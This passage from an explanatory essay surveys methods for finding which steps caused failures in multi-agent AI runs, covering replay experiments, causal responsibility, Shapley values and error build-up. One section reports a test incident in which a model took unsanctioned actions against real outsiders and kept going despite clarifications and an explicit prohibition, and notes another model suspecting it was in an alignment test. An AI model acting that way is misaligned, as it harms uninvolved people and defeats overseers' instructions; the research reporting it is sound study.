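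Ma and colleagues summarise the success rates as 18–28% for Magentic-One and 49% for the mathematics team. These are percentages of re-run trials, not of failed tasks, and a task with three trials had nine chances to succeed.

Testing is useful because it can refute an explanation that might otherwise seem plausible. One refuted hypothesis attributed the failure to the browsing agent not finding a data file, although the agent had already opened it. Ma and colleagues told the agent to open the file and it did so, but the run still failed.

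Most of the undecided cases on the harder tasks came from edits that the agents couldn't carry out. One edit required the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down one page instead. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, *DoVer* could repair three of the undecided cases. The failed tests were still useful because they pointed to a missing capability that no change of plan could have supplied.

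The success rates are harder to interpret because the main experiments have no control in which the same trials restart without an edit. Some trials would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. If an unedited restart worked 20% of the time, an edit that did nothing would still be "confirmed" in about 10% of trials, not far below the 15% and 16% on the two harder sets. Luck may matter even more in the mathematics experiment. That team solved 91% of the problems at the first attempt, so some of its failures were probably due to chance, although the problems it failed are presumably harder than average.

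Ma and colleagues compared *DoVer* with two other ways of repairing the 26 failed runs in the mixed GAIA set. One had a model criticise and rewrite the final answer, and the other added criticism at the end and let the agents work for another round. Neither repaired any of the runs. This is good evidence that going back to the middle of a run helps, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the edit, because neither alternative restarted the agents from the same point.

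### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking ability, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model had described its target as a simulated person in the exercise, so a simple explanation was that it acted this way because it had mistaken a real person for a fictional one.

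Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by editing the information given to the model. In long runs, software periodically replaces the detailed history with a summary that the model writes. The researchers produced such a summary from the point just before a key action and replaced misleading words, such as "personas" for real people. They then added clarifications indicating that the target was a real outsider and that the model was on the live internet. They tested nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, and resumed the run 25 times at each. Another model generated the tools' replies, so nothing reached the real internet.

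Mythos 5 continued the harmful conduct in every observed run, even when the summary contained all 16 clarifications. Once the summary contained about four, the model usually acknowledged, when asked directly, that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test, so ignorance of these facts doesn't explain why it continued. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section explicitly prohibiting the conduct, the model continued in 3 of 25 runs.

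The experiment added the clarifications in random bundles, which changed several facts at once. If the conduct had stopped, it would have been hard to tell which fact was responsible. This matters less because all 16 together made no difference. The prohibition was closer to a single change, although the new section also included another statement that the people were real and an instruction for the model to undo its earlier actions.

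These re-runs start after the model had already been pursuing this approach for some time. They show that correct information would not have stopped it at that stage, but not why it began. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 original runs, or 21%. When runs were restarted from the later point with the full set of clarifications, the conduct continued in all 25. The comparison is rough, because the nine runs include less severe conduct and the later experiment used simulated tools. Still, it suggests that the outcome was largely determined before the point that Järviniemi and colleagues replayed, and that restarting once from the beginning would probably have shown nothing unusual.

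They also resumed the run with other models. Across ten models, including Mythos 5, 42% of the resumed runs continued the conduct. A newer Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, never did. However, Opus 5.5 more often reasoned that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it respects the limits set for it. That suspicion could partly explain its better behaviour.

### Restoring the state

A re-run is a fair test only if it starts from the same state, and a saved copy of that state can look complete when it isn't. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a benchmark in which tools fail at random. They used a fixed script in place of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. When 5% of tool calls failed, 9 of the 24 restored runs differed from the original continuation, and when 20% failed, 20 did.

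The saved files were identical in every byte, but they left out the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. After Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored this too, all 24 runs matched. The error had shown up only in a comparison with the original run. An obvious check, comparing restored copies with each other, would have missed it, because five copies restored from the same file all started from the same wrong position and always agreed.

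In this experiment, the differences never changed the final result, because the script repeated failed calls until they worked. An agent might instead react to a failed call by choosing another route, which could change the result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that none of the re-run methods they reviewed, including *DoVer* and *Causal Agent Replay*, reports how closely restored runs match the originals.

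The language model itself may also give different answers to the same request. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests, with the same random seed, to a model hosted by another company, and none of four repeated calls gave the same answer. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated calls did. Shah attributes such variation partly to hosted services processing many users' requests together, which slightly alters the arithmetic.

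Estimating the chance of success doesn't require exact repetition, as long as restored runs succeed as often as continuations of the original would have. But a developer who wants to know whether a different search would have saved this particular run, with every other chance event unchanged, needs the same random draws in both versions. Shah considers this hard to achieve once the agents in the two versions have started reading different text.

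Tools with lasting effects cause a more basic problem, because a developer can't take back an email or safely issue the same refund 100 times. Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools, and Järviniemi and colleagues used a simulator. Both protect the outside world but may give replies that the real tools would not have given. A model may also suspect that its surroundings are simulated. GPT-6 Astra did so often enough that Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the replays. Even tools that only read information can return different results between runs. If the emissions team searched again a month later, the 2025 report might be the top result, and the searcher's decision would look better for reasons unrelated to the searcher.

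The number of runs required limits how small a difference between steps the method can detect. Running 100 continuations from each of the five steps would take 500 partial runs, and even that is too few to detect the drop at the reader's step reliably. Detecting it four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, would take more than 300 continuations from just before that step and as many from just after it. Testing every step this way is rarely practical for a job with dozens of steps, so guessing first and testing a few suspects, as *DoVer* does, is a sensible compromise, although steps that nobody suspects go untested.

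### Repairs that don't reveal the cause

A change can make a run succeed without correcting whatever went wrong. If someone told the checker that the 2025 figure was 53,000, the emissions run would succeed, but only because the checker had received the answer. *AgenTracer*'s analyser has the true answer when it writes its corrections, so they could contain a hint despite the instruction not to reveal the solution. One safeguard is to give similar help at a step that nobody suspects. If help works equally well anywhere, its success is weak evidence that the suspected step was at fault. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a method called REFLECT that includes such wrong-step controls, along with placebo messages.

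Rewriting the whole answer can also repair more failures than correcting a suspected step. On the programming problems in *CausalFlow*, targeted corrections repaired 41.2% of failures. Having the model criticise and rewrite its own answer repaired 80.3%, with larger edits. The rewrite is better for someone who only wants working code, but it doesn't show which decision needed fixing.

Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each repair the same failed task. Each successful edit shows one way the run could have gone right, without ruling out the others. Testing one step at a time can't determine how to divide responsibility among the steps, so Shah's software also computes Shapley values, which divide an effect among several steps.

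## Failures that several steps cause together

Correcting any one of four steps would usually have made the emissions run succeed. The success rates after each correction add up to 330%, so they can't be read as each step's share of the responsibility for the failure. The total exceeds 100% because the corrections overlap. Once the searcher opens the right report, for example, it no longer matters whether the checker looks at the year.

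Conversely, a run may have two faults that are each enough to make the answer wrong, so correcting only one doesn't fix it. Testing by correcting one step at a time would then miss both faults.

### Joint and overdetermined failures

A joint failure happens only when two or more faults occur together, so repairing any one of them prevents it. If two or more faults are each enough to cause the failure alone, the failure is overdetermined, and repairing only one does not prevent it. Two simplified versions of the emissions run, with chance left out, show the difference.

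In the first version, the agents make only two mistakes, and the answer is wrong because they make both. The searcher opens the 2024 report instead of the 2025 one, and the checker doesn't look at the year. If the searcher had opened the 2025 report, there would have been no error to catch, and if the checker had looked at the year, it would have sent the team back for the right report.

In the second version, nobody has asked the checker to look at years, and the planner copies the limit as 60,000 tonnes instead of 50,000. The searcher again opens the 2024 report. The 2024 figure of 48,000 is under both limits, and the true figure of 53,000 is under the incorrect limit of 60,000. The team therefore needs both the right limit and the right report to answer "over the limit".

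| Repair | Joint failure (searcher, checker) | Overdetermined failure (planner, searcher) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |
| First fault only | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| Second fault only | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| Both faults | Right answer | Right answer |

Let A be 1 if the first fault is present and 0 if it isn't, let B be the same for the second fault, and let F be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. The joint failure requires both faults, so F = min(A, B). The overdetermined failure requires only one of them, so F = max(A, B).

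A developer who tests one repair at a time will misread both cases. In the joint failure, correcting either the searcher or the checker fixes the run, so each looks wholly responsible when tested alone. In the overdetermined failure, correcting only the limit or only the report changes nothing, so both faults look harmless. The second mistake is probably worse, because a developer who keeps only the changes that fix the run will discard two repairs that it needs.

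Definitions based on a single decisive step also have trouble with overdetermined failures. Such a run has no decisive step under Xia and colleagues' definition. Wang and colleagues add a rule for these cases, which is to choose the most helpful correction, but it produces a tie because no single correction helps. They test corrections cumulatively, which would break the tie in favour of the later fault, because the answer first changes when the corrections reach the searcher, even though the planner's fault mattered just as much.

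The same kind of mistake can cause a joint failure or an overdetermined one, depending on its size. Suppose two readers each leave a different factory out of the supplier's total of 53,000 tonnes. If each factory emits 2,000 tonnes, the team reports 49,000, and restoring either factory brings the total back over the limit, so the failure is joint. If each emits 4,000 tonnes, the team reports 45,000, and restoring one factory only raises that to 49,000, so the failure is overdetermined. If one factory emits 4,000 tonnes and the other 2,000, restoring the larger one is enough to bring the total back over the limit, but restoring the smaller one is not.

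### Actual causation

Lawyers reason much as the developer does when they apply the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Both faults in a joint failure pass this test, but neither does in an overdetermined failure.

In *Causes and Explanations*, the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl illustrate the problem using the example of two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. If it takes both matches to burn the forest down, each arsonist is a but-for cause. If either match alone is enough, neither arsonist is a but-for cause, although it would be odd to conclude that nobody caused the fire.

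They replace the but-for test with a definition of "actual cause". It starts from a model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each one depends on the others. An event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The event and the outcome both happened.
- There is some contingency, meaning a setting of the other variables, under which changing X would prevent the outcome. Moving to that contingency without changing X must leave the outcome as it was, even if some of the other variables keep their original values.
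- The event is minimal, so that no part of it meets the first two conditions alone. This prevents "dropping a match and sneezing" from counting as a cause of the fire.

Under the second condition, both arsonists are causes in both versions of the story. The same reasoning applies to the overdetermined emissions run. If the planner had copied the limit correctly, the searcher's choice of report would have decided the answer, so that choice was a cause. By the same argument, the planner's wrong limit was also a cause.

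This gives the intuitive answer but no longer distinguishes the two kinds of failure, since every fault is a cause in both. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, restores the distinction by letting us hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. The planner's actual limit was wrong, so changing the searcher's choice no longer makes a difference. The cause is now the two faults together, and each is only "part of a cause". In a joint failure, each fault is still a cause by itself. This version is more useful for debugging, because in both examples each cause is exactly a set of faults that a developer could repair to fix the run.

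Holding facts fixed also helps when one fault prevents another from happening. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Under the but-for test, Suzy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle would have broken anyway. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw, not Billy's, was the cause.

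Agents can fail in the same way. Suppose again that the reader would have misread the 2025 figure as 53 tonnes, but never did because the searcher opened the 2024 report. If a developer corrects only the searcher, the re-run produces the same wrong answer, this time because of the misreading, and the searcher seems not to have been the cause. The searcher still caused the original failure, because with the right report and no misreading the team would have answered correctly. The original trace doesn't contain the misreading, so a developer would find it only by correcting the searcher and reading the new run.

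### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this idea of causation into a number. If X is a cause of an outcome, its degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on X. If X is not a cause, its degree of responsibility is 0.

Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, changing any one of the six votes reverses the result, so k = 0 and each of those six voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the vote is 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one more switch could reverse the result, so k = 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6.

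Each fault in the joint failure has a degree of 1. In the overdetermined failure, repairing one fault prevents the failure only if the other is repaired too, so k = 1 and each fault has a degree of 1/2. For faults like these, the smallest successful repair that includes a given fault fixes k + 1 faults. A degree of 1/2 therefore means that fixing that fault alone will not be enough.

By design, these numbers do not have to add up to 1. Chockler and Halpern suggest using them to measure fault tolerance. A component with a degree of 1 is critical. If several components could each produce the result alone, the system can lose some of them safely.

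The measure can give several faults the same degree even when one matters more than the others. In a run that combines the two versions of the emissions example, the planner copies the wrong limit, the searcher opens the wrong report and the checker fails to check the year. To succeed, the team needs the right limit and needs either the searcher or the checker to do its job. Every successful repair includes the planner, but all three faults have a degree of 1/2 because each belongs to a pair whose repair would be enough. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes this criticism using an example with the same structure, in which one player belongs to both responsible pairs.

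Responsibility in this sense also leaves out what an agent knew. Chockler and Halpern account for that with a separate measure, "blame", which is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected to bear, given what it knew before acting. They describe a firing squad of ten marksmen in which only one has live bullets and nobody knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

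In the joint failure, the checker's degree of responsibility is 1. If it had reason to think 1 page in 20 came from the wrong year, and no other agent would catch the error, its degree of blame for approving the figure is only 0.05. One can also calculate blame from what an agent should have known. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking a patient's blood pressure, although the medical literature documents the danger. For an AI agent, the obvious equivalent is ignoring an instruction it received.

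### Dividing a failure with Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, and they divide a total so that the parts add up. Imagine that the contributors join a group one at a time, in random order, and that each receives credit for the change it makes on joining. A contributor's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For a set N of n steps, where v(S) is the value of a group S, step i receives

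φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i. In Shah's software, v(S) is the chance of a bad outcome when the steps in S keep their original actions and the agent decides all the others afresh.

Shah tested this on an artificial chain of three steps, in which the run fails only if the first two steps both go wrong. The third step has no effect. Each of the first two steps has a chance q of going wrong when redrawn. Shah reports a total effect of 0.91, which equals 1 − q², so q = 0.3. If we start from a run in which both steps went wrong, the chances of failure are as follows:

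| Steps that keep their original actions | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | q² = 0.09 |
| First only | q = 0.30 |
| Second only | q = 0.30 |
| Both | 1 |

The first step joins the group either before or after the second. If it joins before, the chance of failure rises from 0.09 to 0.30, a change of 0.21. If it joins after, the chance rises from 0.30 to 1, a change of 0.70. Its Shapley value is the average of these:

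φ₁ = ½ [ (q − q²) + (1 − q) ] = (1 − q²)/2 = 0.455

The second step gets the same value, and the two steps together account for the whole 0.91. Shah's program, which estimates the values by sampling, gave 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and about zero for the third.

Ordinary re-runs overcount how much the steps contribute to a failure. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the chance of failure falls from 1 to 0.09, an apparent effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second step leaves the first one wrong, so the chance falls only to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, even though redrawing both steps lowers the chance of failure by only 0.91.

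Shapley values are harder to use on a real run. An exact calculation needs the value of every possible group of steps, which means 32 groups for a run of five steps and more than a billion for thirty. Shah therefore samples random orders, pairing each with its reverse to reduce the noise. Some groups also make little sense when steps depend on each other. For example, the software might keep the checker's original message, "48,000 matches the page", after a redrawn reader has reported 53,000, so the average includes situations that could never have arisen.

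There is a more basic limit even when the calculation is exact. Take the two simplified emissions runs, and suppose that a redrawn step always goes right. In the joint failure, v is 0 for neither fault, 0 for either one alone and 1 for both. In the overdetermined failure, v is 0 for neither and 1 for the other three groups. The first fault's value is

- joint: ½ [ (0 − 0) + (1 − 0) ] = ½
- overdetermined: ½ [ (1 − 0) + (1 − 1) ] = ½

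Joint and overdetermined failures differ only in when a fault receives credit. The second fault added gets all the credit in a joint failure, while the first gets it all in an overdetermined one. Averaging over both orders removes this difference, so a developer can't use the average to decide whether one repair will be enough.

| Measure, for each fault | Joint failure | Overdetermined failure |
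|---|---|---|
| Effect of repairing it alone | 1 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | ½ |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

Allowing for chance doesn't really solve this. With q = 0.3, each fault gets 0.245 in an overdetermined failure and 0.455 in a joint one, but the split between the two steps is still equal in both cases. The scores differ because redrawing both steps would lead to failure more often when either mistake is enough, which leaves less of the failure to divide between them.

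Shapley values do better than the degree of responsibility in the run with three faults. The planner gets the largest share, 2/3, because no repair works without it, and the searcher and checker get 1/6 each. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* attributes the difference between the two measures to their purposes. Its Shapley-based value compares the players within one situation, while Chockler and Halpern designed the degree of responsibility for comparisons between situations.

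### Testing repairs in combination

If testing repairs separately is misleading, the obvious alternative is to try them together. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) tested this on simulated payment problems. In each episode, an agent decides what to do about one customer's order, using information from systems such as a payment processor and a bank feed. Messages to these systems may arrive late, twice, out of order or not at all, so the agent may, for example, refuse to ship an order that the customer has already paid for.

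Sharma began with cases that the agent handled correctly, added known faults, and confirmed that the agent then lost money. Each episode also included harmless message faults as distractors. In an earlier version without them, blaming the earliest faulty message gave the right answer every time. Another group of episodes had no harmful message faults, and the agent lost money through its own decisions.

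The main comparison was between repairing each message separately and looking for a "minimal sufficient set", the smallest set of messages that can be repaired together to remove the loss. The table shows how often each method identified a planted cause.

| Planted cause | Episodes | Separate repairs | Minimal sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message fault | 169 | 100% | 100% |
| Two faults, harmful only together (joint) | 126 | 100% | 100% |
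| Two faults, each enough alone (overdetermined) | 70 | 0% | 100% |
| The agent's own decision | 180 | 100% | 100% |

As Sharma points out, the 0% follows from arithmetic. If neither repair has any effect alone, a method that scores them separately must score both zero. The re-run counts are more informative. Finding a minimal sufficient set took an average of 2.3 re-runs per episode, compared with 8.4 for testing every message separately and 280.1 for Shapley values, which also identified every planted cause. Searching for combinations can take fewer re-runs than testing single repairs because the search stops at the first set that works.

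Sharma also measured how often faults interacted in 320 episodes with losses from message faults. In 27.8% of them, the effects of repairing each fault separately did not add up to the effect of repairing them all. In 5.6%, no single repair had any effect, but repairing every fault did. In one episode, the agent lost $28 after one message went missing and others arrived out of order. Repairing either fault would have prevented the loss, so testing them separately would have attributed the full $28 to each, while Shapley values attributed $14 to each.

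The percentages depend on how Sharma's simulator generates faults, so they are weak evidence of how often real systems fail this way. The agents were also fixed programs, not language models. They always do the same thing in the same situation, so one re-run is enough to show whether a repair works. Language models would need many re-runs for every combination, and Sharma leaves open whether the results hold for them.

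Faults can also cancel out. One of Sharma's programs shipped orders at the first sign of payment, and message faults saved it money on average, because the missing message was sometimes one that would have caused a mistake. If the planner in the emissions team had copied the limit as 40,000, the 2024 figure of 48,000 would have led to the right answer, "over the limit". Correcting only the limit would then have made the answer wrong.

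A method also can't find a cause that it never varies. When Sharma tested only changes to the agent's own actions, the method attributed the failure to the agent in all 365 episodes with harmful message faults. This result, too, was inevitable, but real tools can have the same limitation. If a broken search index had hidden the 2025 report, a tool that varied only the agents' decisions could identify the searcher as the cause, but never the index.

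One minimal sufficient set is enough for someone who wants a working repair. In a joint failure, though, a search that stops at the first success finds only one of the two faults. In *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the whole family of minimal repairs, meaning every set that fixes the run and contains no smaller set that does. For the joint emissions run, the family is {searcher} and {checker}. For the overdetermined run, it contains only {planner, searcher}. For the run with three faults, it is {planner, searcher} and {planner, checker}, so the planner needs repair whatever else the developer repairs.

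To save re-runs, Li and colleagues first discard messages that could not have influenced the result. They test the remaining messages one at a time, then test pairs that might work together. A pair qualifies only if the messages come from different agents, neither depends on the other, and both feed into some later step.

They tried this on 24 arithmetic problems with a team of four agents, all running on a small language model. A planner gave work to two solvers, and a fourth agent combined their results. The researchers altered the number that one or both solvers sent. In eight cases the team needed both numbers repaired, and testing messages one at a time failed in all eight. So did a language model that read the log without re-running anything. The new method found the complete family in all 24 cases, with an average of 10 model calls instead of the 21 needed to try every single message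 and pair. (Li and colleagues name the cases after the repairs, so their "Joint-AND" cases are overdetermined failures and their "Alternative-OR" cases are joint ones.)

The same study shows how Shapley values can mislead. On 90 simulated workflows, Li and colleagues took the two messages with the highest Shapley values as the repair. This was right whenever the workflow needed two repairs and wrong whenever one was enough.

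The restriction on pairs is a serious limitation for chains of decisions. Li and colleagues included 30 simulated workflows in which one faulty message depended on the other, and by design their method returned no result for any of them. In the emissions run, every step depends on the one before it, so the method would not test any pair. The method also needs an accurate map of which messages influence which. When the researchers hid 10% of the links, the share of families it recovered fell from 100% to 55%. It also repairs each message by restoring a correct version, which the researchers have but a developer usually doesn't.

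### Cook's argument against root causes

In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook (1998) goes further and argues that looking for the root cause of an accident is a mistake. Cook was writing about systems such as hospitals, transport and power generation. His argument rests on several claims that apply to software agents to different degrees.

The first is that dangerous systems have many layers of defence, such as backup equipment, training and procedures, which stop most problems before they do harm. Many agents have fewer. The emissions team has only one, the checker, and a single agent working alone may have none. One bad step can then be enough to cause a failure, as the misleading file search was in one of Shen and colleagues' coding runs.

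Cook argues that because the defences usually work, a catastrophe requires several small failures to combine. Each failure is necessary, but they are sufficient only together, which makes the catastrophe a joint failure. This can't be true of every accident, because in an overdetermined failure no single fault is necessary.

Cook also claims that complex systems always contain flaws, which people regard as minor because no flaw causes an accident on its own. Evidence from agents fits this claim well, since many of the successful customer-service runs that Cao and colleagues re-examined contained hidden violations. The emissions planner could likewise have omitted the year in hundreds of successful runs before the omission mattered.

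Cook concludes from these claims that an accident has no isolated cause, and that naming a "root cause" reflects a social need to blame something specific. The first conclusion is right in the sense that no single fault is enough to cause a joint failure. But repairing any one of the faults would have prevented that failure, so a developer has several possible repairs to choose from.

Cook is sceptical about such repairs. He argues that the same accident is unlikely to happen again because the mixture of flaws keeps changing, and that a new safeguard complicates the system and gives it new ways to fail. The concern about complexity applies to agents, since a second checker would add messages that the other agents have to read and might misunderstand. But the argument about repetition is much weaker for agents, because a company may use the same model and instructions for thousands of similar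 questions. A team whose planner omits the year and whose checker ignores the omission could fail in the same way every week.

Some evidence suggests that useful repairs are often local. For 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), Bonagiri and colleagues found a correction to a single step that appeared to fix the run. The proportion ranged from 22% on difficult web-search questions to 52% on school mathematics. They conclude that many failures are "localized rather than systemic".

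Repairing a run by correcting one step doesn't count against Cook, however, because a joint failure can also be repaired that way. Better evidence against Cook is that most of the repaired runs had only one or two steps where a correction changed the result. If many faults had been jointly necessary, correcting any one of them should have worked. But the software tried only three corrections per step, so it may have missed others that would have worked. The runs it couldn't repair are also hard to interpret. Some may have been overdetermined, while in others the agent had never found the information it needed, which no correction to its reasoning could supply.

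In a joint failure, any of the candidate repairs would have saved the run, so that run alone can't show a developer which one to make. The developer has to look at other runs to see how often each fault occurs and how many different failures it contributes to. In the emissions team, having the planner name the year would prevent only the failures that begin with a missing year, while having the checker look at the year would catch a report from the wrong year, whatever led the searcher to open it. That is a good reason to fix the checker first, even though it made the last mistake.

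## How errors build up and spread along a chain

The emissions team made four mistakes in five steps, and many agents work through dozens or hundreds of steps. How often long runs fail depends on how often a step goes wrong and what happens afterward.

### Multiplying step accuracy

Analyses of how errors build up usually start with a simple model in which a task takes N steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the task. The chance of success is then p^N.

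Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the length at which the chance of success falls to a given level s:

N = ln s / ln p

| Step accuracy | Success falls below 80% at | Success falls below 50% at |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 steps | 7 steps |
| 95% | 5 steps | 14 steps |
| 99% | 23 steps | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 224 steps | 693 steps |

Small gains in per-step accuracy therefore matter a great deal for long tasks. An increase from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a single-step test, but it lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

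The calculation assumes that accuracy stays constant, that a mistake at one step doesn't make mistakes at other steps more likely, and that nobody corrects mistakes. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for illustration. The last one doesn't hold in the emissions run. The run's starting chance of success, 0.80, would correspond to a step accuracy of 95.6% over five steps. Under the simple model, the planner's omission would have made the run fail, but 70 of 100 runs still succeed after it.

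In practice, success falls as chains get longer, often roughly along the predicted curve. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models, most of them now old, on artificial tasks of different lengths. A curve of the form p^N fitted better than a straight line or a sudden cliff in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet in the longer runs, average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. A good fit to the curve is therefore weak evidence that step accuracy stays constant.

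Recent models show the decline too. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for simulated 3D worlds in which each stage must set off the next. With 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 (running in Anthropic's coding tool) scored about a fifth of what they scored on short chains. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's coding tool, so the software around a model also affects how quickly its performance falls.

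How errors build up also depends on the kind of work. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) compared tasks that take a person under five minutes with tasks that take over two hours. The score, which gives partial credit for finished subtasks, fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. One possible reason is that a long document task can consist of many similar, independent pieces, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. The N in the formula should count dependent steps, and human working time is a poor proxy for their number.

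### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant from turn to turn, using a task that requires almost no planning or knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it is given one word and adds the matching number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake.

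Accuracy on individual turns had fallen. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the drop wasn't simply due to an early mistake making every later total wrong.

Models might do worse because the conversation gets longer, or because it fills up with their own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the whole history was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

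Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too became less accurate as the researchers added mistakes to it.

Because the researchers controlled the errors themselves, task difficulty can't explain the result, which makes it the best evidence that one mistake can cause another. The evidence is rather narrow, since most of what agents do is very different from adding up numbers from a list, but Sinha and colleagues report signs of the same effect on three more realistic agent benchmarks.

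Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which reason before answering, were about as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation of the text. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Asking the non-thinking models to check their own answers did not fully remove the effect of earlier errors.

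This is encouraging because today's leading agents mostly reason before they act, but it's unclear how far the result extends. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), models lost 10% to 62% of their performance, averaged over subject areas, when the conversation already contained mistakes. They lost more as the number of mistakes grew. They also became more confident after seeing an earlier answer, even a wrong one.

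Resistance to self-conditioning also does not protect a run whose later steps depend on the earlier ones being right. In the running-total task, a model with the wrong total can still add the next number correctly. But in the emissions run, a reader that thinks everything through afresh is still working from the 2024 report.

Sinha and colleagues found that removing old messages reduced self-conditioning. But Mittal found that success fell faster with length when the software passed on only a summary of the current state than when the model kept the full history. These results are compatible because a history contains both mistakes and information the agent needs. A running total is easy to carry forward as one number, but in a messier task, whoever shortens the history has to know which parts matter.

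Writing down the needed information can help. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested the same Qwen3 models and found that they could keep a counter accurate if they wrote it out at every step, although their running totals failed. The counter was also an easier task, because each step only added one.

### How wrong steps cluster

Mistakes in real agent runs also cluster. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. They counted a step as wrong if the agent's decision was mistaken given the evidence it had at the time and led the task away from any route to success. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

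A model with two states, "right" and "wrong", shows what these rates imply. Let a = 0.030 be the chance of moving from right to wrong, and b = 0.404 the chance of staying wrong. If w is the long-run share of wrong steps, moves into the wrong state must balance moves out of it:

(1 − w)a = w(1 − b), so w = a / (a + 1 − b) = 0.030 / 0.626 = 0.048

About 4.8% of steps are wrong. Each cluster of wrong steps lasts 1 / (1 − b) = 1.7 steps on average, and about 33 right steps separate one cluster from the next.

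When errors cluster, the simple formula underestimates the share of runs with no wrong step. If 4.8% of steps were wrong independently, only 23% of 30-step runs would be error-free. In the two-state model the figure is 0.97^30, or 40%, because the same number of mistakes is concentrated in fewer runs.

In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues report, 737 of 17,117 steps were wrong, which is 4.3% and close to the model's prediction. But 306 of the 565 runs, or 54%, had no wrong steps, even though the average run was 30 steps long. The mismatch with the model is larger in computer use, where the two-state model predicts that about 18% of average-length runs would have no wrong steps, and the actual figure was 55%. Short runs are more often free of wrong steps, so variation in length explains part of this mismatch, but probably not all of it.

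The likely explanation is that some runs are much worse than others. If a task is too hard for an agent, the agent will get many steps wrong, and wrong steps will tend to follow wrong steps even if none causes the next. Suppose that the agent gets 66% of steps wrong in 4.4% of runs and 2% wrong in the rest, with each mistake independent of the others. Pooling these runs gives an error rate of 3.0% after a right step and about 41% after a wrong one, almost exactly the rates in software engineering. It also predicts that 52% of 30-step runs have no wrong step, which is closer to the real figure than the two-state model's estimate.

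This invented mixture means that the jump from 3.0% to 40.4% can't by itself measure how much one mistake causes the next, though it doesn't show that agents' mistakes are independent. Comparing steps within the same run removes differences between tasks. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) made this comparison for a related measure, whether an agent called a tool that most successful runs on the task did not use. After one such call, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual, against a baseline of 18.1%. Differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain that increase, but a hard stretch within a task could. An agent may also call several unusual tools in a row because it is following a different, good route.

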